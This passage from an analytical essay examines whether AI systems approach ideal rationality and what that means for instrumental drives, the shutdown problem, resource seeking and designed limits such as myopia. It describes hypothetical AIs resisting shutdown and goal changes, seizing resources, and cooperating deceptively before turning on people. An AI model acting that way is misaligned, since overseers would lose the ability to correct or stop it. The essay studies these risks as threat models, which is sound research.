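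METR reports that the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time have grown at very similar rates. So newer models succeed more often on tasks of any fixed length. They remain less dependable on the longest tasks they can do, partly because those tasks keep getting longer.

### Systems that could repair themselves

None of these studies lets a system look for its own inconsistencies and rewrite itself to remove them, so none directly tests the thesis of convergent rationality. The trends with model size mostly reflect current training. Mazeika and colleagues think that larger models' utilities become more alike because their training texts overlap, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that small models gain coherence when developers train them to imitate larger ones. Either trend could change if training methods change.

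Other results concern methods that a self-improving system could use, such as reasoning before it answers or averaging several attempts. It could also train itself to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* points out that coherence tests need no correct answers or human feedback, so a developer can easily generate many of them. A self-improving system could do the same. It would also have to check its forecasts against what happens, or it might learn to assign a probability of 50% to everything.

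Such a system might not want to repair its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models showed a greater tendency to give lower ratings to reversals of stronger preferences. If a self-improving system acted on ratings like these, it could correct its probabilities and still protect goals that conflict with each other. Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that current models would act on such ratings.

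Long tasks are difficult regardless of how a system was trained. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a system completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it catches nine in ten of those mistakes before they do harm, it succeeds 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world often can't undo its actions, so it can't try several times and average the results. It has to catch its mistakes before it acts. By Omohundro's argument, it has a strong reason to get better at this, because these mistakes make it fail at its own goals.

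## What the answer changes in predictions about advanced AI

The best-known predictions about how advanced AI systems will behave concern instrumental drives, which are tendencies to seek things, such as resources, because they help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have such drives unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Whether AI systems approach ideal rationality matters much more to this prediction if only near-ideal reasoners have these drives than if badly flawed reasoners have them too.

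### How much rationality each drive requires

Omohundro illustrates self-protection with a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. An unplugged robot can't win, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. To do this, the robot needs a goal that lies partly in the future, the knowledge that losing power would hinder that goal, and some way to prevent the loss. It doesn't need coherent preferences. The courier with circular preferences among three rounds would still fight to keep her job if she preferred all three to having no work.

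In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro claimed that the drives apply to limited systems "almost as strongly" as to fully rational ones. His evidence is that insects with entirely pre-programmed responses avoid predators expertly. But those responses evolved because insects without them died. A spam filter is also a limited system, and it does nothing to protect itself, because it doesn't plan and nobody selected it for survival. The claim therefore seems right for limited systems that plan or were selected for survival, and wrong for many others.

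The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version relies on planning ability. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He doesn't assume that intelligent agents become coherent, since an agent that refuses to bet loses little by having incoherent probabilities.

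Goal preservation requires more self-knowledge. If someone changed the robot's goal to include checkers, it would win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to resist. To recognize that reason, it must know what its goals are and foresee what it would do with different ones. Bostrom considers this drive more basic than survival for software, because a program whose copies share its goal has little reason to care which copy keeps running. He also allows exceptions, since an agent might, for instance, adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. Inconsistent preferences make goal preservation harder to predict. The courier has no ranking of the rounds to protect, and the theory can't be used to predict which of her three preferences she would defend.

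Resources such as money and computing power help with most goals, so even a mediocre planner will often want more. The prediction that a system with a modest goal will never have enough comes closest to needing an ideal agent. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them to be surer, gathering resources for further checks. Suppose its first count leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, and each recount divides that chance by ten. The fifth recount lowers the risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. An exact maximiser with nothing better to do would still make that recount, but an agent content with a risk of one in a million would stop after the third.

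### A model of an exact maximiser

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled resource seeking mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent always picks the plan that leads to the best final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region and can get more resources out of it than it has to put in. If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there.

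In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent gets a point for every 1 in its own region, which starts as four 0s, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region that also has four bits. Using only its own bits, it can burn two and switch the other two, for 2 points. If it burns all the neighbouring bits instead, it can switch all four of its own and get 4 points. The agent would spare the neighbouring region only if it valued keeping that region intact at 2 points or more.

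Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that exact maximisation more or less requires omniscience, and that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave like this. The model also handles self-preservation crudely, because the agent is outside the modelled universe. They still expect a powerful approximate maximiser to strip the region of resources if it can work out how.

In the toy example, an agent needs to look only two moves ahead, burning and then switching, to see a use for its neighbour's bits, though it might waste some of its own. An agent that looks only one move ahead sees no point in burning anything. In the real world, thousands of steps may lie between seizing a resource and benefiting from it, so an agent's reliability over long tasks may matter more than its coherence.

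### Whether the drives need competitors

Goertzel doubted that AI systems must have these drives. In his first dialogue with Muehlhauser (Muehlhauser and Goertzel), he said that Omohundro's argument relies on evolutionary ideas, and so works only for a population of fairly distinct AI systems competing for resources. He thought it would fail for a network of minds less separate than human minds. Muehlhauser didn't expect a population of competing systems either, but replied that the argument did not require one.

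Muehlhauser seems right about systems that plan, since a robot can't win games once it is unplugged, whether or not it has rivals. Bostrom even expects unlimited resource seeking to be clearest in a system without rivals, because rivals might already have taken the resources within reach. Goertzel's doubt has more force for systems that don't plan, because these, like insects, would need some process of selection to give them the drives.

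In the second dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel also objected to Bostrom's inference that AI systems will probably pursue whatever helps with a "wide range" of goals. He pointed out that a wide range of goals need not include nearly all of them, and that engineers may build AI systems carefully instead of leaving their goals to a process like natural selection.

Later work has strengthened this objection. Suppose staying switched on can lead to any of three outcomes, and shutdown leads to a fourth. If you assign values to the outcomes at random, then three times out of four the best one requires staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind about optimal agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.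 *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to preserve its desires and keep its options open. But he would give no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival.

These doubts would apply even to a perfectly rational agent, because they concern its goals. Predictions about whether an agent will seek power also depend on its options. If an agent is choosing between a power station and a newspaper, each may give it more power for some purposes, so a general desire for power doesn't determine its choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better if agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

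A system could also be dangerous without being very rational. Krueger imagines AI systems that have many human-like biases but think fast enough to outcompete people. He also imagines a substance that turns any matter into copies of itself and has no model of the world. If it doubled every minute and could always reach fresh material, one gram would grow to the mass of the Earth in about an hour and a half. Rohin Shah replied that developers are trying to make AI systems intelligent, not to make them replicate quickly, so this possibility gives people nothing to act on. Krueger's biased but fast thinkers are harder to dismiss, since a company can drive a competitor out of business even if its board votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

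### Limits that designers build in

If some dangers depend on rationality, designers might leave part of it out. For instance, an agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to prepare a takeover that wouldn't succeed until next year.

The main objection is that this limit may not last in a useful form. Donald Hobson's short-sighted agent, for example, would build a successor that cares only about one particular hour, even when that hour is long past. He imagined this successor ruling the universe aeons later and devoting all its resources to time travel and to the possibility that its clock is wrong.

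Krueger answered that an agent that optimises only its current decision, without planning ahead, would probably build no successors except by accident. Such an agent seems safer, but people want AI systems to carry out projects that last for months, so developers may remove this limit on planning even if the system never would.

Satisficing is not clearly safe either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could meet almost any set standard by building a powerful maximiser to do the work.

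In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to do better by shutting down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions, which include transitive preferences, reasoning backwards from the possible endings, and caring about tampering with the button only for its results.

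Thornley's solution is to make the agent's preferences incomplete. It can rank two outcomes if shutdown comes at the same time in both, but has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Suppose a trading program would rather have $120 than $100 when it shuts down on Tuesday. It has no preference between $120 with a Tuesday shutdown and $500 with a Friday shutdown, so adding $10 to either amount gives it no reason to change the date.

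Thornley adds conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each shutdown date is. If someone offers to disable Tuesday's shutdown button for $10, paying would leave the agent $10 poorer whether it shut down on Tuesday or Friday. The payment would otherwise change only the odds of the two dates, so the agent refuses. Thornley's rule about options already turned down still protects such an agent from money pumps.

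The main objection is that the gaps in an agent's preferences may close. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents gain by filling them. An agent might also settle arbitrarily on a plan that ends on Friday, then carry out every step, including any that keep the agent running. Thornley's extra conditions rule out giving anything up to take such steps, but training would have to instil those conditions, and later training or self-modification could remove them. Petersen proved that some gaps can last, but not that these particular ones would.

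The conditions also leave a loophole, because the program will still choose the most profitable strategy even if it runs on a server that the operators can't switch off. And the proposal relies on the agent being very rational in every other respect, because an erratic agent might disable the button for no reason.

### Whether ideal agents are worth studying

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They consider it nearly certain that AI systems could develop the drives he describes. Showing that AI systems very likely will develop them requires further assumptions, such as that an AI system's goals will be simpler than human morality.

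Some researchers think Omohundro's model of advanced AI would be useful even if it were wrong, just as supply and demand curves are useful although they describe simplified buyers and sellers. A designer could explain which of the model's assumptions a particular system violates and whether this makes the system safer. The comparison is a little generous, because economists can check their curves against millions of sales, while nobody can yet check Omohundro's model against a superintelligent system.

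In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the hope behind such models. He described a mindset in which people believe intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as momentum does in physics. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism and its surroundings. He wrote that one sign of this mindset is thinking that contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even if they have no clear bad consequences. Existing research on how much incoherence harms people gives that view little support.

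Comparing rationality to fitness still leaves room for useful predictions, because biologists have exact mathematics for how fitness differences affect a population. If 1% of a population carries a gene that gives a 1% advantage per generation, about half will carry it after about 460 generations, whatever the gene does. A theory of rationality might similarly predict that inconsistencies that put a system at a disadvantage will fade, without predicting which ones a given system has.

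Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, debated the essay with Shah and Abram Demski, and later concluded that they had partly been talking past each other. Shah had taken Ngo's doubt to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as a theory of liberalism, while Demski had taken it to mean about as real as population genetics. The difference matters to anyone who wants to design a safe system from the theory, because engineers could calculate with something like population genetics but could do little more than organise their thoughts with something like a theory of liberalism.

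### What an observer should expect

The three positions predict different mistakes.

| | AI comes close to ideal reasoning | AI reasons well enough to meet a fixed standard | AI resembles the best program for its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that persist | Those due to missing information or to problems too hard for any machine | Any that leave results above the standard | Those that would take more computing to avoid than they are worth |
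| Mistakes that disappear | Nearly all others, including harmless contradictions | Those that push results below the standard | Costly ones that are easy to avoid, and more of them as computing gets cheaper |
| What is easiest to predict | The result, if the observer knows the goal | Habits and repeated mistakes | How behaviour changes with the stakes and the available computing |

An observer could test these predictions by finding a harmless mistake and raising the stakes. Suppose the delivery planner's vans carry books, and it always allows five minutes too many for traffic on market days, although its records show the right figure. The vans still arrive before noon. A near-ideal planner would not make this mistake. A planner that only has to meet the noon deadline could keep making it even if the vans started carrying blood, as long as they still arrived in time. If developers keep looking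 for the best program, the mistake might survive while the vans carry books, but should disappear once five minutes can affect a patient.

The results a highly capable system will achieve are easier to predict than the actions it will take to achieve them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain this with a chess program. You can't foresee its next move, but you can be confident that it will beat you. Similarly, people might correctly predict an AI system's harmful goal and still fail to foresee how the system would achieve it.

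Bostrom adds that such a system could cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal, then turn on people as soon as its situation changed. A less rational system with the same goal might misjudge its chances and act against them too early. The attempt could still do great harm, but if it failed, the system's operators would have a warning.
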